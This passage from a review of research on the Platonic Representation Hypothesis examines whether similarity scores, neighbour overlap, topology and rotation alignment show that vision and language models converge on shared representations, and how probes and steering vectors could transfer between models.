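Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size can inflate these scores. Wide layers raise CKA even between unrelated point clouds. For two clouds of n random points that vary equally in d dimensions, the expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 points, that is 0.20 in 256 dimensions, 0.50 in 1,024 and 0.80 in 4,096. The effect is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly in a few directions. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and a deeper model provides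 more chances of a high score.

Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the images, recalculates the best score many times, and takes the 95th percentile, τ, as the new zero:

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if this is negative.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. After correction, the correlation with the language model's performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for a measure based on the Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global geometry.

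### What agreement between neighbours implies for loops

Almost all items can have the same nearest neighbours in two networks even if only one network arranges them in a loop. Suppose 100 items lie evenly along an open curve in one network and, in the same order, around a ring in another. The 98 items between the ends of the curve have the same two nearest neighbours in both networks, and the two end items each share one. The average overlap is therefore 0.99. The disputed curve of years in GPT-2 is close to this case.

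Two models can disagree about distances and still share a loop, since two rings of months with different spacing have the same topology. Persistence diagrams depend on distances, so Gröger and colleagues' result weakens the case for matching diagrams more than the case for matching loops.

These scores have two further limitations. They average over a broad sample of Wikipedia images, so a ring of twelve months would barely affect them. They are also used to test whether agreement grows with capability, and a ring that already exists in GPT-2 small could recur in every larger model without producing that trend.

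*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses topology directly, by counting the links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. These links are the ones that merge separate pieces as the distance scale grows. After Gröger and colleagues' correction, all 204 pairs agreed significantly, and agreement generally grew with model size. The paper concludes that global structure converges too, provided that the measure ignores distances.

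A tree has no loops, so this result concerns only connected pieces. It may also mostly reflect local structure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove that the tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, assuming that no two distances are equal. In the pairs of vision and language models they examined, about 88 per cent of the links the two trees shared were these nearest-neighbour links. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but they could not establish that this agreement grows with size.

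Shi and colleagues also re-examined global geometry by measuring how CKA changes with model size in four language-model families, using rank correlations averaged over the vision models.

| Language-model family | Trend in CKA with size, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

They traced the changes to the step that takes the best score over all layers. The chance level in this step depends on the layer with the most effective dimensions, and it can grow faster than the real score. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, so their individual trends are weak evidence. Without the usual capping of extreme activations, the middle-layer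 trends in BLOOMZ reversed for both CKA and neighbour overlap. It is therefore too early to say whether global geometry converges.

### Larger datasets and better captions

Koepke and colleagues argue that even the "local" agreement is coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are about 1 per cent of the collection, and in such a small collection an item's nearest neighbour may have little to do with it. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the overlap between vision and language models dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of the larger collection. Overlap remained much higher between models trained on the same kind of data, at 0.35 to 0.62 in collections of 1 million and 15 million items.

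The researchers infer that image and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. One of their own results does not fit this well. When they compared how the two kinds of model rank the distances between images, agreement within single classes of object was 77 to 85 per cent of the level found between vision models, but overall it was only 51 to 58 per cent.

Shi and colleagues measured how much the ten nearest neighbours of each item overlap between models as a set of images and captions grows 64-fold, from 256 to 16,384. At the typical rates of decline they measured, pairs of Pythia models that differ only in seed would keep about 96 per cent of their original overlap, pairs of different vision models 42 per cent, vision–language pairs 9 per cent, and unrelated models under 2 per cent. Most topological claims concern two image networks or two language models,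 so the failure of images and text to match in detail is not strong evidence against them.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) defends part of the original hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues had found that recent language models no longer follow the trend towards better agreement with vision. Herbst and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that whether they do depends on the captions. The correlation between agreement and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.26 and 0.46 on two collections with short, noisy captions, but 0.66 on one with careful descriptions. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Agreement had no significant relation to performance on a mathematics test.

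*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the whole debate on philosophical grounds, because two sets of activations can vary together without representing the same thing. A pattern that responds to both horses and grassy fields might represent either or both, and a similarity score cannot show which. The paper proposes looking at how the network uses its representations in a task, much as the steering experiments do for weekdays.

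### Aligning language models by rotation

If two models have the same geometry in different coordinates, a rotation should align their activations. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* with five small language models from different developers: four transformers (Qwen2.5, Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo) and Mamba, a state-space model. They averaged each model's activations over the tokens of each short text, reduced them to 100 principal components, and rotated all five sets towards their common average.

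They fitted the rotations on 128 texts and tested them on 32 others. For each test text, they took the rotated vector from one model and checked whether its nearest neighbour in another model represented the same text. Guessing would be right 3 per cent of the time. For comparison, they also fitted an unrestricted linear map, which can stretch as well as rotate, between each pair of models.

| Depth | Rotation | Linear map |
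|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 91–93% | 82–85% |
| 25 to 75 per cent of the way through | 26–40% | 56–67% |

At the final layer, the rotation works well and beats the more flexible linear map, which has far more numbers to estimate from 128 examples. The rotation does much worse in the middle layers. One likely reason is that two directions carry at least 98 per cent of the variation in the middle of the four transformers. A rotation leaves these directions dominant, whereas a linear map can shrink them and amplify the rest. The middle layers may therefore share more information than the rotation shows.

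Herbst and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern: the best matches were always between layers other than the last. They used larger models and compared neighbours instead of fitting a rotation, so the two results do not directly conflict. Together, the results show that no fixed depth is reliable for comparing models.

The rotation also did poorly on some kinds of text. With ten candidates to choose from, it identified 90 per cent of commands and lists, which it had not seen during fitting, but only 30 per cent of mathematical expressions and 24 per cent of texts full of symbols. It identified 81 per cent of ordinary prose with many numbers, so numbers alone do not explain the poor results. Each type had only ten examples. The texts used for fitting may also be partly responsible. Accuracy on code and on languages other than English rose from 45 to 84 per cent once the researchers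 included such texts in the fit, and including mathematical texts might help in the same way.

A rotation leaves the persistence diagram unchanged, but a linear map that stretches the space can change it considerably. If a linear map stretches a circle of twelve evenly spaced points fourfold in one direction, opposite sides of the ring link up before the ring is complete. The diagram then shows several short-lived loops instead of one long-lived loop, although the points are still in the same order around an ellipse. Two middle layers that match only after stretching could therefore have the same ring of months but quite different diagrams.

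### From matching activations to working parts

A more demanding test is to take something that works in one model and use it in another. An early version is model stitching, which joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another with a small trained connector. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), cited by Koepke and colleagues, found that early layers of image networks were more interchangeable than later ones. According to Herbst and colleagues, Zhang and co-workers (2025) joined separately trained vision and language models using small connecting layers and limited paired data, and outperformed CLIP, a model trained on images and text together.

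The same idea applies to linear probes and steering vectors. Suppose a matrix M turns an activation x in model A into a good approximation, Mx, of the corresponding activation in model B. If a probe in B computes w·y + b from an activation y, then (Mᵀw)·x + b should give the same answer in A. Steering vectors transfer by a different rule. If adding u changes the behaviour of B, the corresponding change in A is to add M⁻¹u. For a rotation, M⁻¹ and Mᵀ are the same, so probes and steering vectors transfer in the same way. For any other linear map they generally differ, so a direction transferred as a probe may read a concept correctly in A but be the wrong direction for changing it.

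Features from sparse autoencoders are harder to transfer because each autoencoder learns its own dictionary and nothing links an entry in one to an entry in another. One way around this is to train a single autoencoder on several vision models at once, as Thasarathan and co-workers did, according to Mahner and colleagues.

Any of these transfers may fail even when retrieval accuracy is high. Picking the right text out of 32 mostly requires detecting broad differences in subject and style, while a weekday probe has to separate "Monday" from "Tuesday" in otherwise identical sentences. One could test the weekday ring directly by fitting M between Llama and Mistral on sentences without weekdays, using it to map the plane of Llama's ring into Mistral, and checking whether moving activations within that plane changes Mistral's answers.

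Such a test needs to control for simpler explanations. In Gabriel and colleagues' study, a question's position in the common space reflected its type, which made position seem to predict whether Pythia would answer correctly. Pythia got all 24 arithmetic questions wrong and 21 of 24 factual questions right. Among the factual questions alone, the researchers could no longer detect a link between position and correctness.
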